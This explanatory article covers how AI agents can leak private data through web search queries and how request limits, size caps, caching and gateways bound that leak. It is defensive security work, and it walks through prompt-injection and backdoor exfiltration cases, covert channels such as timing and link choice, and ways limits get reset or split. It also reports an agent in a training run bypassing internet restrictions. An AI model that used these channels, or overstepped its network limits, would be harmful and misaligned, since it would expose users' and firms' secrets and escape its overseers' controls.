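# Request limits, size caps and caching as defences against data leaking through an AI agent's research queries

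## How can a research query carry private data out?

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools to, for example, read files, run code or search the web. Companies let agents read private material and search the web because much office work requires both. Each search sends text out of the company's protected environment, and that text can include anything the agent has read. Security engineers call the unauthorised transfer of data out of such an environment exfiltration.

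Many defences against exfiltration depend on recognising a leak, using a filter or a second model to classify each query as harmless or suspicious. Request limits, size caps and caching apply to every query alike. They restrict how often an agent may send queries, how long each query and answer may be, and whether a repeated query goes out at all. This limits how much data can leak even if nobody notices the attack. How useful this limit is depends on what has gone wrong with the agent and on which side of the exchange the private data sits.

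### One ordinary task

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack using an ordinary scenario. Someone at a mechanical engineering firm asks an agent to find gear suppliers. The agent has a web search tool and can read the firm's internal knowledge base, which also contains the budget of a confidential project.

The agent reads internal documents to learn what kind of gears the firm needs. At this point, no text has left the protected environment, assuming the language model counts as inside it. That assumption is open to question, because the model often runs on someone else's servers. Duffield also makes it in a blog post about separating an agent's research from the rest of its work.

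The agent then writes a research query, which is any request for information that it sends to a search engine, a web page or another language model. All the agent's queries first pass through a gateway, a component that the agent cannot alter and that enforces the firm's limits. NVIDIA describes such a gateway in its OpenShell software. Every outbound connection from the agent's sandbox runs through a proxy, which blocks any destination that the network policy does not list and can decrypt the traffic to check individual requests. Without decryption, a gateway can measure the traffic roughly but cannot tell whether two queries are the same.

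When the gateway forwards a query, the query's text crosses the boundary. So do the message's length, the time it was sent and the choice of page, and any of these can serve as a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. Willison, in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, reported an example in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude could open only web addresses it had already been shown, not ones it had composed. Ayush Paul still extracted a user's name, home city and employer through the agent's choice of which ready-made links to follow. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

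Someone outside the boundary writes the answer that comes in, and it may contain more than the question called for. Data padding is content added to a query or an answer beyond what the question needs. It can hide data in an outgoing query or instructions in an incoming answer. Engineers also use "padding" to describe fixed-size messages, a defence that makes every message the same length so that nobody can learn anything from the length.

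After reading the answer, the agent decides whether to send another query. Whoever receives the queries can infer that decision from whether another one arrives. The wording of the new query can depend on both the private documents and the last answer. Whoever controls the answers is therefore in something like a conversation with the agent, and each round sends one more message out and one more in.

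### How an agent becomes compromised

The agent looking for gears has done nothing wrong, but honest agents can leak private data too. In *A Research Agent Can Leak Private Files Through Its Search Queries*, Schmalbach retells an example in which a company name, a percentage and a month, all sensible search terms, together disclosed a fact from a private file. The limits, however, are mainly a defence against a compromised agent, one that acts against its user's interest because of injected instructions, a backdoor or its own misbehaviour.

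In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Rall and colleagues tested this by hiding instructions in a web page that the user had asked the agent to summarise. The agent was to look up a secret in the knowledge base and send it off with a further web request. The researchers tested 28 models, running 1,068 variants of the attack (89 templates in 12 versions) once on each. The attack succeeded in 72.4% of attempts against xAI's Grok 4 and in 0.0% against six models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. Model size explained little of the difference. The attack succeeded three times as often against Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, as against the smaller Llama 3.3.

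The newest of these models date from 2025, and the researchers added no protection beyond the models' own training. They also sent the agent straight to the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get that page into the agent's search results. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current products. The method of theft is a better guide, and it took a single outgoing request beyond the page the user wanted.

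Prompt injection has worked on commercial products too. Radware's *ShadowLeak* documents how one crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, when connected to a user's Gmail, send inbox data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so it would not have passed through a gateway on the customer's network. The limits therefore have to be applied where the queries leave.

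A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) is the fullest study of a backdoor that steals data through research queries. In its scenario, an attacker fine-tunes an openly available model, presents it as a specialist for some group of users, such as people who care for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, and publishes it for download. The trigger is one to five ordinary words from that field, so users set it off by asking normal questions. The model then reads what the system has stored about the user from earlier sessions and sends it to the attacker's server in a request that looks like a documentation search.

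Zhang and Pei built backdoored versions of three open models and ran them in a sandbox with synthetic user data. The backdoor fired on 94.3% to 98.8% of queries containing the trigger, depending on the model, the field and the length of the trigger. With triggers of two or more words, it fired on at most 0.3% of ordinary queries. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality, fell by less than 1%, so a user testing the model before adopting it would have seen little sign of the backdoor.

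The researchers also placed two guardrail products, which screen retrieved text for injected instructions, between the attacker's server and the agent. When the attacker's answers contained only relevant information, more than 98% of them got through. These answers contained nothing for the products to detect, because the stolen data travelled the other way, in the agent's query.

Zhang and Pei estimate that about 7.8 of 10 profile fields would leak within five turns if the attacker's answers also steered the conversation so that the user revealed more each turn. They calculated this from single-turn success rates and did not observe it in conversations, and they assumed a user who always cooperates. With a 25% chance per turn that the user keeps talking and the trigger stays active, their estimate drops to about 0.8 fields. The 7.8 figure is rough even under its own assumptions, because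 the formula they print for this adjustment gives between 5 and 6 fields for a fully cooperative user.

An agent can also misbehave without an attacker, when training has left it with habits or aims that its developer did not intend. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that in September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to protect AI laboratories against the most capable states, treats compromised or misaligned models that might sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves as a distinct form of insider threat. It does not yet contain measures specific to misaligned models.

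A volume limit lets the same number of characters leave whether the agent is following an injected instruction or a trained backdoor, but an attacker can make better use of those characters with a backdoor. An attacker who injects an instruction has to spell out in plain view what the agent should send and how. One who trains a backdoor can teach the model a code in advance, so that an innocent-looking question may carry a message no reader would suspect.

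Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, names three conditions that together make an agent vulnerable to data leaks: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. These conditions describe prompt injection, but a backdoored or misbehaving model needs no untrusted content, so cleaning up what the agent reads does not stop it. Developers cannot rely on training to eliminate the problem either, since Anthropic itself expects that protection in the model layer will never be completely effective. Every form of compromise still needs a way to send the data out, and a gateway acts on that outgoing channel.

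### Where the secret leaves

Three layouts are common enough to keep apart, because a limit that works in one can be nearly useless in another.

In the simplest case, an agent that holds secrets queries the open web. Rall and colleagues and Zhang and Pei both ran experiments of this kind. The secret leaves in the query, and the attacker can own the destination, so the gateway is the only barrier between the agent and the attacker. How much can leak depends on how many queries go out and how much each can hold. Capping the size of the answers does not stop the secret from leaving, though it does leave less room for hostile instructions in them.

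A more cautious design keeps the agent with the private files off the web. When this isolated agent needs information, it asks a separate research model, which has web access but no private files, and the gateway sits between the two. A secret can still leave in the query, but to reach an outside attacker, the research model must include it in its own searches. This extra step probably blocks some ways of concealing a secret. A message hidden in odd spellings may not survive when the research model rephrases the question, though a plain fact ("the budget is four million") easily can. A web page can also compromise the research model by prompt injection, and the model's next answer can then pass hostile instructions to the isolated agent, so the answers coming back deserve more attention than a first look suggests.

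Duffield's proposal is similar. It splits the work into a research phase and an execution phase, and lets the developer decide which phase can see the codebase. If a person passes the ticket from one phase to the next, they can remove anything confidential first. OpenAI separates the stages in time. According to its *Agent internet access*, the setup scripts for a cloud task in Codex, its coding agent, run with full internet access, and the agent then takes over with access off by default. A user can turn access back on, but OpenAI lists exfiltration of code or secrets among the risks.

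When an outsider queries a model that holds private data, the data can leak through the model's answers rather than through the queries. Capping the length of queries does almost nothing to prevent this, since a very short question can produce a long answer. The request limit has to apply to each caller over time rather than to each task, because an outsider who has used up one task's allowance can start another.

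According to the risk analysis in *memorywire* (2026), a specification for storing and retrieving what agents remember, a caller who has the right identifier can extract everything an agent has stored. The format allows at most 1,000 results per call, so one call cannot empty a large store, but it does not limit the number of calls. Its designers plan to add a budget for each agent. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the private data is the model's numerical weights, which an adversary might smuggle off the server inside ordinary-looking responses. The defence checks those responses, which is guaranteed either to catch the adversary or to force them to keep the rate of exfiltration below a provable limit.

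### The three limits and who has proposed them

A request limit, the maximum number of research queries an agent may send in one task, has the clearest endorsement as a defence against leaks. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the tool Claude uses to open web pages, suggests that developers concerned about exfiltration disable the tool, restrict it to known safe domains, or limit the number of requests. In the edition for Claude Opus 4.6, the limit had no default value, so it applied only if a developer set it. The edition for Claude Opus 5.5 still includes the setting. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a study of how a malicious tool can extract an agent's memory, describes the limits on tool calls in current agent frameworks as an obstacle to the attack, because each round of extraction uses up one call and reaching the limit ends the loop with an error that may give the attack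 away.

A size cap limits the length of one query or one answer, and a gateway needs a separate cap for each. For outgoing traffic, Zhang and Pei recommend a similar measure that they have not tested. They would give every tool a quota on volume and on how random the contents of a web address may look, along with a list of approved destinations. Anthropic's tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, but Anthropic doesn't give a security reason for this limit. It presents the tool's cap on fetched content as a way to save tokens, the units of text that a model processes and a customer pays for. Thiergart and colleagues would apply the principle to hardware by physically restricting outbound bandwidth around the systems that hold a laboratory's model weights, which should prevent theft of the weights even if other security measures fail.

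A caching window is the period during which a repeated query gets its answer from a stored copy instead of a new outside request. A query answered this way sends nothing outside, so it can't leak data. Anthropic also caches fetched pages, but it does so to improve performance and avoid redundant requests, and makes no claim about leaks. OpenAI's training run went further, since the agent was supposed to work from an offline copy of the web and send nothing outside.

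Request limits, size caps and caching were proposed separately. Anthropic's tool contains some version of all three, but Anthropic recommends only the request limit against exfiltration. Together, the three can produce a leakage bound, which is the largest number of bits that could leave under a given set of limits, whatever the agent does. A rule about single queries cannot produce such a bound. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a guard that checks one outgoing call at a time, but it leaves open the question of split exfiltration, where the agent sends a secret over several requests in pieces small enough to pass.

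## How much data can a limited number of queries carry?

The number of different request patterns an agent could send limits how much data it can leak. Suppose a compromised agent and an attacker share a code in which each pattern stands for a different secret. No such code can have more entries than there are patterns, so a gateway that reduces the number of patterns lowers this limit.

Such a choice is usually measured in bits. One bit can distinguish between two equally likely answers, two bits among four, and k bits among 2^k. A choice among P patterns therefore carries log₂ P bits, where log₂ P is the power of 2 that equals P. For example, a choice among 1,024 patterns carries 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024.

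### Counting the patterns

Let N be the request limit for one task, and let M be the number of different requests that an observer could tell apart. An agent that sends nothing produces one pattern. An agent that sends one request can produce M patterns, and an agent that sends two can produce M^2, since any first request can come before any second. Adding up every length from zero to N gives the leakage bound for the task:

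log₂(1 + M + M^2 + … + M^N) bits.

When M is large, the longest patterns far outnumber the rest, so the bound is close to N × log₂ M. The error in this approximation is less than log₂(M/(M − 1)) bits for any M above 1. This limit is one bit when M is 2 and about 0.0014 bits when M is 1,024.

The shortcut fails when M is 1, meaning that the agent can send only one fixed request. N × log₂ M is then zero, but the true bound is not, because the agent can still choose whether to send the request. With N = 1 there are two patterns, which carry one bit. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026), a design for a monitor that inspects what agents send out, accepts that an agent can always leak this one bit. With N = 20 the agent can send the request anywhere from 0 to 20 times, which makes 21 patterns, or about 4.4 bits.

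The bound stays the same even if an attacker writes the answers and uses them to steer the agent from one query to the next. Whatever the attacker replies, the outgoing traffic is still one of the patterns already counted, and the attacker learns nothing from their own replies. Steering only helps the agent use the available capacity well, for example by telling it which file to look for.

Over several tasks, the numbers of possible query patterns multiply and the bits add, so the bound for T tasks is T times the bound for one. An agent reaches this bound only if it sends a different part of the secret in each task. An agent that remembers nothing between tasks may not leak less, because the attacker can keep track and name the next part in an answer to a query. The bound also assumes that someone other than the agent decides how many tasks there are. If the agent can start new tasks itself,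 each with a fresh allowance, the total has no bound.

The gateway might allow the agent that looks for gear suppliers 20 queries per task, each 200 characters long and written in an alphabet of 64 symbols. Since 64 is 2^6, each character carries up to 6 bits. Metere uses the same figure for base64, a common way of writing arbitrary data in 64 printable characters. One query can then carry up to 1,200 bits, and the task up to 24,000 bits, or 3,000 bytes, about a page of plain text. Allowing queries shorter than 200 characters adds only about 0.02 bits per query.

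Whether 3,000 bytes per task is a lot depends on the secret. A 256-bit encryption key fits in 43 characters of a single query, leaving 157 characters for a plausible question about gears. A customer database of 10 million bytes (10 MB) needs 3,334 tasks, so a firm that runs 100 tasks a day would lose it in about five weeks if every query carried stolen data. If the agent first compressed the database to a fifth of its size, 667 tasks would be enough.

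The calculation assumes a 64-symbol alphabet, which the gateway has to enforce. Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems, has room for about 1.1 million characters. A gateway that accepted all of them would allow about 20 bits per character, or about 4,000 bits in the same 200 characters.

Now suppose the gateway allows no free text and the agent may only open pages from an approved list of 1,024. Each request carries 10 bits, however long the web address is, and 20 requests carry about 200 bits. Leaking the database would now take 400,000 tasks, while leaking the key would take two.

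The attacker might not need that second task, though. After the first, they know 200 of the key's 256 bits, which leaves 2^56 possibilities, about 72 quadrillion. DES, the American encryption standard of the 1970s, used 56-bit keys, and by the late 1990s purpose-built machines could try them all. An attacker who holds a file encrypted with the key can test guesses against it, and so could find the remaining bits without using the agent again. In general, a leak of B bits can multiply the attacker's chance of guessing a secret by up to 2^B, so a limit slightly below the length of a key gives little protection.

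### What the observer can tell apart

M is easy to underestimate, because it counts every difference that an observer could notice, covert channels included, and not just the wording.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system in which an agent never gets a raw network connection. It can only ask for kinds of action that its task declared in advance, and a gateway carries them out. Even in this strict design, they list four channels that remain:

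- Timing: the agent varies the interval between its calls.
- Size: the agent chooses between legitimate outputs of different lengths.
- Presence: the agent makes a call or leaves it out.
- Content selection: the agent chooses among several legitimate summaries, phrasings or orderings.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that covert channels cannot be completely eliminated, and aim to make them narrow and easy to monitor. Most of their countermeasures reduce M. Their system would group outside requests into fixed time windows, so an observer could distinguish fewer sending times. It would send output as fixed-size messages, and the gateway would pad short ones with random bytes. In sensitive settings, it would force output into templates with a fixed set of permitted values. Rate limits and budgets would restrict N.

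None of the countermeasures in this list specifically addresses presence. A gateway could close this channel by always sending exactly N requests, adding made-up ones when the agent makes fewer. But this would reduce the leak very little when M is large, because the shorter patterns contribute little to the total. *AgenticOS* is also only a design, and it has no measurements to support its claim that the remaining bandwidth would be hard to exploit in practice.

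When an agent can vary two things independently, the numbers of options multiply, so the bits add. The figures of 24,000 and 200 bits both leave out timing, which starts to matter once the gateway has closed the wider channels. If an observer can distinguish eight different delays before each request, timing adds 3 bits per request, or 60 bits per task. That is negligible for the agent that writes free text, which can already send 24,000 bits. For the agent that picks from 1,024 pages, it raises the total from 200 to 260 bits, enough to send the whole 256-bit key in one task.

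| What the agent can vary | Bits per request | Bits in a task of up to 20 requests | Tasks to send a 256-bit key | Tasks to send 10 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only how often it sends one fixed request | – | 4.4 | 59 | about 18 million |
| Choice among 1,024 pages | 10 | 200 | 2 | 400,000 |
| Choice among 1,024 pages and eight delays | 13 | 260 | 1 | 307,693 |
| 200 characters from 64 symbols | 1,200 | 24,000 | 1 | 3,334 |

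*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) gives separate capacity formulas for presence, choice, count, order, timing and size, such as log₂(k!) bits for the order in which an agent opens k pages. Adding these up for one agent would count some of the leak twice, because the number and order of the requests are already part of the pattern. M should therefore include only the differences between single requests.

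M also depends on who is watching. An attacker who owns the receiving server reads the full text of each query. Someone who can only watch encrypted network traffic sees roughly how much the agent sent, when and to whom. The 200 bits for the approved pages apply to an attacker who learns of every page the agent opens. An attacker who controls just one of the 1,024 pages, and ignores timing, learns only how many of the 20 requests came to that page, which is 4.4 bits again. A defender seldom knows which attacker to expect, so a bound meant to hold in every case has to assume the one who sees most.

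### Why a low rate does not protect a short secret

The idea of tolerating a small leak and limiting its size is more than fifty years old. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program corresponds to a compromised agent, and the supervising operating system corresponds to the gateway.

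Lampson listed ways data could escape, including files, messages and the bill for the service. The owner has to see the bill, and the program could encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it would take much more drastic measures. He also introduced the term "covert channels", with the example of the load a program puts on the computer. In his terms, a research query is a legitimate channel, like the bill, and its timing is a covert one.

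One complete solution is to forbid the program to call any other program, which Lampson dismissed as impractical. Another is to let the customer determine everything the program feeds into its channels. For an agent, the user would have to fix all the queries before the agent saw any private data, and a research agent that could not choose its own queries would be of limited use. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next, but this does not help when an agent can read the same secret file again in every task. Random disturbance does not close a channel either, because a suitable code gets the message through reliably, if slowly, as long as the program has any effect on what the receiver sees. Because full enforcement could take a lot of resources, Lampson suggested bounding the capacity of the covert channels as a less demanding alternative for customers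 who would accept some leakage.

Engineers normally state capacity as a rate, in bits per second or per use of the channel. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argued that a rate is not enough to judge the danger. They started from Claude Shannon's definition of capacity for a channel without noise: the logarithm of the number of different messages that fit into a given time, divided by that time, as the time grows without limit. This definition therefore describes very long messages rather than short ones such as passwords.

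The paper's main example is a channel in which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. The first bit takes one clock tick, so sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks. The average rate falls towards zero as n grows, so the capacity is exactly zero. Despite its zero capacity, the channel delivers any 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts a second, a four-digit PIN, which needs 14 bits, gets out in about four and a half hours, while a 256-bit key would in practice never get out.

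A channel that delivers 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards has zero capacity, because capacity measures the long-run rate. An agent that may send only 20 queries in total is similar. Its long-run rate is also zero, even though those queries can leak 3,000 bytes.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. Under this criterion, a security policy should state how long a message the system may leak, in how much time and how accurately. They thought the limits should be stricter for more sensitive data but did not set them, so the criterion is unfinished as a pass-or-fail test. Even so, its three quantities can be used to distinguish fairly well between the kinds of secret that an office agent handles.

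An encryption key is useless to the attacker unless nearly every bit arrives correctly, and it loses most of its value when the firm replaces it, so slowing the leak or introducing errors can help protect it. A project budget is harder to protect because it takes few bits to send, and an approximate figure may do almost as much damage as the exact one. If the attacker knows that the budget is below ten million and wants it to the nearest hundred thousand, there are 100 possibilities, or 6.6 bits. A single choice among 1,024 pages carries 10 bits, which is more than enough. Whether the firm is about to buy a competitor is a single bit, so no request limit above zero protects it.

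The leakage bound avoids part of this difficulty because it is a total. It is the logarithm in Shannon's definition before dividing by time, so it does not average out bursts. Converting it into bits per day would bring the problem back. Current designs are open to the same objection because they state their goals as rates. Metere wants to keep a key, a credential or a customer record from being exfiltrated "at a useful rate", and Zhao and colleagues hope for low-bandwidth channels. Any rate that lets a research agent work may well be useful to a thief who wants a credential of a few dozen characters. Low rates protect large secrets, such as model weights, much better.

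### How much an ordinary query carries

The bound is the amount of data an agent could send if it used the full capacity of every query. An ordinary query carries far less, because most of the 2^1,200 possible strings of 200 characters are gibberish, and someone who knew the task and had seen the previous search results could predict a good part of what an honest agent would ask next. Adding up the capacity of all past queries would therefore greatly overstate how much data had leaked.

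Kevin Borders and Atul Prakash tried to measure the difference for people browsing the web. *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* presented a first version of their method, and *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (Borders and Prakash, 2009) followed a year later. A patent application, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (Borders, 2009), describes the improved version and its results in detail.

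Borders and Prakash set out to measure how much of each request an outsider could not have predicted, because searching outgoing traffic for stolen data fails once the thief disguises the data. Their software predicts each request from earlier requests, the pages that servers have sent back and the rules of the web protocol, and counts only the departures from that prediction. The browser's name and preferred language, which accompany every request, count the first time and after that only when they change. If the user follows a link, the software counts the choice of link, not the length of its address. It counts 2 bits for identifying the group of known links that the address belongs to and log₂ n bits for identifying one of the n links in that group. If the address differs from every known link, the software adds the size of the edits that would turn the closest link into the actual address.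 Text that a user types into a form counts in full.

The patent application also estimates how much data the timing of requests can carry. It assumes that an observer can distinguish 16 moments per second and counts 6 bits for a request that comes within three seconds of the last one, rising to 13 bits for a gap of up to about 100 seconds. With at least 6 bits per request, timing would add at least 120 bits to the 200 that the page-picking agent can send in 20 requests.

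Borders tested the method on 507,505 requests from ten volunteers over 30 days. The average request was 980 bytes. Gzip, given all the earlier traffic to work from, reduced this to 132 bytes. The new method reduced it to 15.8 bytes, or 1.6% of the raw size. In one demonstration, Borders hid a 100-kilobyte leak in a day's browsing. The leak was barely visible in the raw volume but stood out clearly once the software had removed everything predictable.

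Even so, 15.8 bytes is about 126 bits, so the unpredictable part of three average requests could hold a 256-bit key. Requests varied widely, from a few bytes each for those that matched a known link to a few hundred for many of the others. In a half-hour session on a simple blog, where the software could predict almost every address, 136 requests contained only 262 unpredictable bytes. Timing made up 45% of these and the choice of links another 33%, which fits the arithmetic above, since timing becomes the largest channel when the wording is nearly fixed.

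The measurement also depends on how well the software predicts requests. The first version could not run the scripts that build many web addresses, and it counted 37,218 unpredictable bytes in a half-hour webmail session of 508 requests. The second version could run them, and it counted 3,964 in what appears to be the same session, even though it also included timing. Most of the original figure therefore came from the software's failure to predict requests, not from information supplied by the user. Borders accepts this kind of error because the method is meant to overestimate a leak and never to underestimate it.

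The 1.6% figure would not apply well to a research agent. The volunteers mostly clicked on links, and their browsers fetched images and scripts automatically, but an agent's search queries are free text, which the method counts in full. Borders also left out the contents of webmail messages to protect the volunteers' privacy, and these were probably the traffic most like an agent's queries. The method should work better when an agent opens pages from a list of search results, because the gateway has already seen the list. The method also needs a gateway that decrypts the traffic.

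A more basic reason not to replace the bound with the measured figure is that the average of 15.8 bytes comes from people who, as far as Borders knew, were not leaking anything. A compromised agent need not behave like them. If it fills a query with 1,200 bits of stolen data, the method will record a large number, but the query will already be at the gateway, and only a rule that blocks queries with large measurements will stop it.

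Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied the opposite case, in which the model that answers holds the secret and an outsider tries to extract it by asking questions. They define the bits leaked per query as the mutual information between what the attacker sees and what the attacker wants to know, which is the average amount by which one answer reduces the attacker's uncertainty. Their main result is that the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to this leak, so an attacker who learns twice as much from each answer needs about half as many questions.

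The experiments covered seven language models and three kinds of attack: extracting a model's hidden instructions, getting it to produce harmful text, and recovering articles it had supposedly unlearned. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries to succeed. They needed about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities the model assigned to each word, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. The inverse relation between the information revealed per query and the number of queries needed held closely for attackers who adapted each question to the previous answers. It did not hold for attackers who only rephrased a fixed set of questions, and they needed far more attempts.

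In one version of their formula, an attacker who wants to recover a secret with K possible values, with a small error probability ε, needs at least ((1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1) / I queries, where I is the number of bits leaked per query. For a 256-bit key, 10 bits per query and an error close to zero, this gives 26 queries. The counting argument also gives 26 for an agent that picks from 1,024 pages, so by either method the attacker needs two tasks of 20 requests each to get the key.

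Kaneko and Baldwin's simpler and more prominent formula, log₂(1/ε) / I, is less reliable as a guaranteed minimum number of queries. If the secret is a single yes or no and one answer reveals it outright, that answer leaks one bit, and one query is enough to be certain. Yet for an error of one in a thousand, the formula gives a minimum of ten. The inverse relation they observed does not depend on this formula, but a defender should not use it to decide how many queries are safe.

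The numbers from these experiments are only an analogy for research queries, and the figure of a thousand attempts is not reassuring. The models were not deliberately leaking data, so the attackers had to work with whatever the models happened to reveal. A compromised agent already has the secret and will word each query to carry as much of it as possible, and a 256-bit key fits in one query.

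## What does a limit on requests per task prevent?

The request limit is the N in the leakage bound. For the agent that looks for gear suppliers, lowering it from 20 queries to 10 halves the maximum leak per task, from 3,000 bytes to 1,500. A single query can still carry as much as before, including a whole encryption key. The bound holds only if the gateway counts every request and the agent cannot restart the count.

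### How the gateway counts

When someone starts a task, the software that launches the agent registers the task with the gateway, which starts a request counter at zero. The software also ties the agent's network connection to that task, so the gateway can assign each request to the right task without relying on anything the agent writes. If the agent could name its own task, it could give a new name with every query and get a new counter each time.

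For each request, the gateway looks up the task's counter. If the count is below the limit, it adds one and forwards the request. Otherwise, it refuses the request and sends nothing out. The agent learns of the refusal but has no tool that can access the counter.

A limit written in a configuration file may not be enforced. *Chapter 3* of Microsoft's tutorial for its agent-control toolkit shows developers how to write `max_tool_calls: 3` into a policy file, but the toolkit does not enforce that number. The developer's application has to read it, count the calls and stop the agent. The tutorial's sample program does this, allowing three calls and refusing the fourth and fifth. A developer who copies the policy file but not the counting code has no limit. The sample program also keeps the count in an ordinary variable, which a compromised agent could change if it could run code in the same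 program. A counter at the gateway avoids both problems.

### A fixed count or a refilling one

The number in Microsoft's policy file is a fixed count. The tutorial also offers a token bucket, a counter that refills over time. A token here is permission to make one request, not a unit of text. The example bucket holds three tokens and gains one per second, so an agent can send three requests at once but has to wait a second for the fourth.

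Microsoft recommends the fixed count for setting a total that an agent should never exceed, and the token bucket for protecting an outside service from too many requests at once. It notes that developers often use both. The aim is to prevent high bills, exhausted quotas and overloaded databases. Microsoft does not mention leaks, and the two limits differ greatly as defences against them.

In a task that lasts t seconds, the example bucket allows 3 + t requests. If each is a 200-character query of the kind described earlier, which can carry 150 bytes, the total grows with the length of the task:

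| Length of task | Requests the bucket allows | Data they can carry | Data under a fixed limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 63 | 9 kB | 3 kB |
| 10 minutes | 603 | 90 kB | 3 kB |
| 1 hour | 3,603 | 540 kB | 3 kB |
| 8 hours | 28,803 | 4.3 MB | 3 kB |

At this rate, a single task could leak the 10 MB customer database in about eighteen and a half hours. With the fixed limit, the thief needs 3,334 tasks.

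A slower refill does not solve the problem. A bucket that starts with three tokens could gain only one every 28 minutes if it had to hold an eight-hour task to 20 requests. An honest agent that needed four searches in its first minute would then wait nearly half an hour for the fourth. A refill rate limits the total number of requests only when the task also has a time limit. Under the example bucket, a task that must end within ten minutes cannot exceed 603 requests.

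The token bucket does have one advantage, which is that it spreads requests out. A fixed count lets an agent send its whole allowance within a second, before anyone could react to an alert. A gateway that applies both limits spreads requests out and keeps the cap on total requests.

### What counts as one request

The gateway should count outgoing messages rather than the agent's tool calls, because several ordinary features of agent software mean that the messages can far outnumber the calls.

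Agents often retry failed requests. A failed request should still count toward the limit, because the server may have read it before returning an error. If failures did not count, an attacker who owned the server could answer every query with an error and go on collecting queries indefinitely. The gateway can exclude retries that it makes itself by resending an identical message under a fixed rule, because the agent does not control them and so cannot use them to signal anything.

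A redirect is a response that sends the visitor to another address. If the gateway follows redirects automatically, the agent does not choose the extra hops, but they can take the data to a server that the gateway has not checked. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a link can start on a trusted site and end on an attacker's. The gateway therefore has to check every hop against its destination rules. The simplest policy is to count every hop towards the request limit as well, which stops a chain of redirects from continuing forever.

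Some search tools accept several queries in one call. Five queries in a batch can leak as much data as five sent separately, so they should count as five requests towards the limit.

Agents also make calls in parallel, so the gateway has to check the count and raise it in one indivisible step before it forwards a request. If it raised the count only when an answer came back, an agent with one request left could send ten at the same moment, and all ten would pass.

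An agent needs a cap on total calls even if its parallel calls are capped. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper about attacks that run up an agent's bills, sets separate caps on consecutive rounds of tool use, calls per round and total calls. Of the three, only the cap on total calls limits how much can leak in a session, because the other two start again with each new run. The strict setting allows 3 rounds, 2 calls per round and 10 calls in total, so an unbroken run can make only 6 calls, and the total cap matters only if the session contains more than one run. The relaxed setting allows 10 rounds and 5 calls per round, so an unbroken run could reach 50 calls if the total cap did not stop it at 30.

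An agent may hand parts of its work to sub-agents, which are further model instances with their own instructions and tools. If each had its own limit of 20 requests, an agent and its ten sub-agents could together make 220. Sub-agents' requests should therefore count towards the limit of the task that created them.

Separate counters for separate tools cause the same problem. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a guard that blocks each tool after 100 calls in a session, to defend against runaway agents, and rejects any text argument longer than 10,000 characters, to defend against bulk exfiltration. If each call has one text argument, an agent can still send a million characters per session through a single tool, or 750,000 bytes in a 64-symbol alphabet. With one tool for searching and another for opening pages, it can send twice that.

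### One product's limits

Unique AI's *Security Risk Assessment* lists the limits on the web search tool in a platform that organisations deploy. The agent works in rounds, 5 by default and never more than 10. In each round it can make up to 10 tool calls by default and never more than 50. One search call can contain up to 5 steps by default, each a search or a page to read. The platform drops repeated calls with identical arguments and makes at most 10 outside requests at the same time.

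Because these limits multiply, the default settings of 5 rounds, 10 calls per round and 5 steps per call allow 250 searches or page visits. Raising rounds and calls to their hard caps allows 2,500. The true maximum may be one round lower, because the platform removes the tools in the last round so that the model has to write an answer. Unique's own worst case is ten web searches in sequence, which counts rounds but not the calls and steps inside them.

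If each step can carry 150 bytes, the default settings allow 37,500 bytes to leak in a single turn of the conversation. The limit resets when the user sends another message. Filtering out duplicate queries does not reduce the total, since a compromised agent can change one character per query.

The caps protect against endless loops, as Unique AI says. Unique AI also rates the risk from prompt injection as low, arguing that the worst result would be a misleading answer, but this assessment omits outgoing requests. In some search modes, the model can tell the tool to read any web address and can search the organisation's internal documents in the same turn. A model following injected instructions could therefore put internal text into an address. Unique AI discusses these freely chosen addresses only as a way to reach machines inside the organisation's own network. Organisations can route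 the tool's traffic through their own proxy, which could limit the total number of requests.

### How new tasks reset the limit

A 2024 attack on ChatGPT shows both the strength and the weakness of a limit that resets with each message. At the time, ChatGPT was supposed to open only web addresses that appeared in the user's message, and at most ten per message. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, hid instructions and a set of addresses in a block of code that a victim might paste into the chat. ChatGPT then revealed the victim's postal code by choosing which of the permitted addresses to open for each digit.

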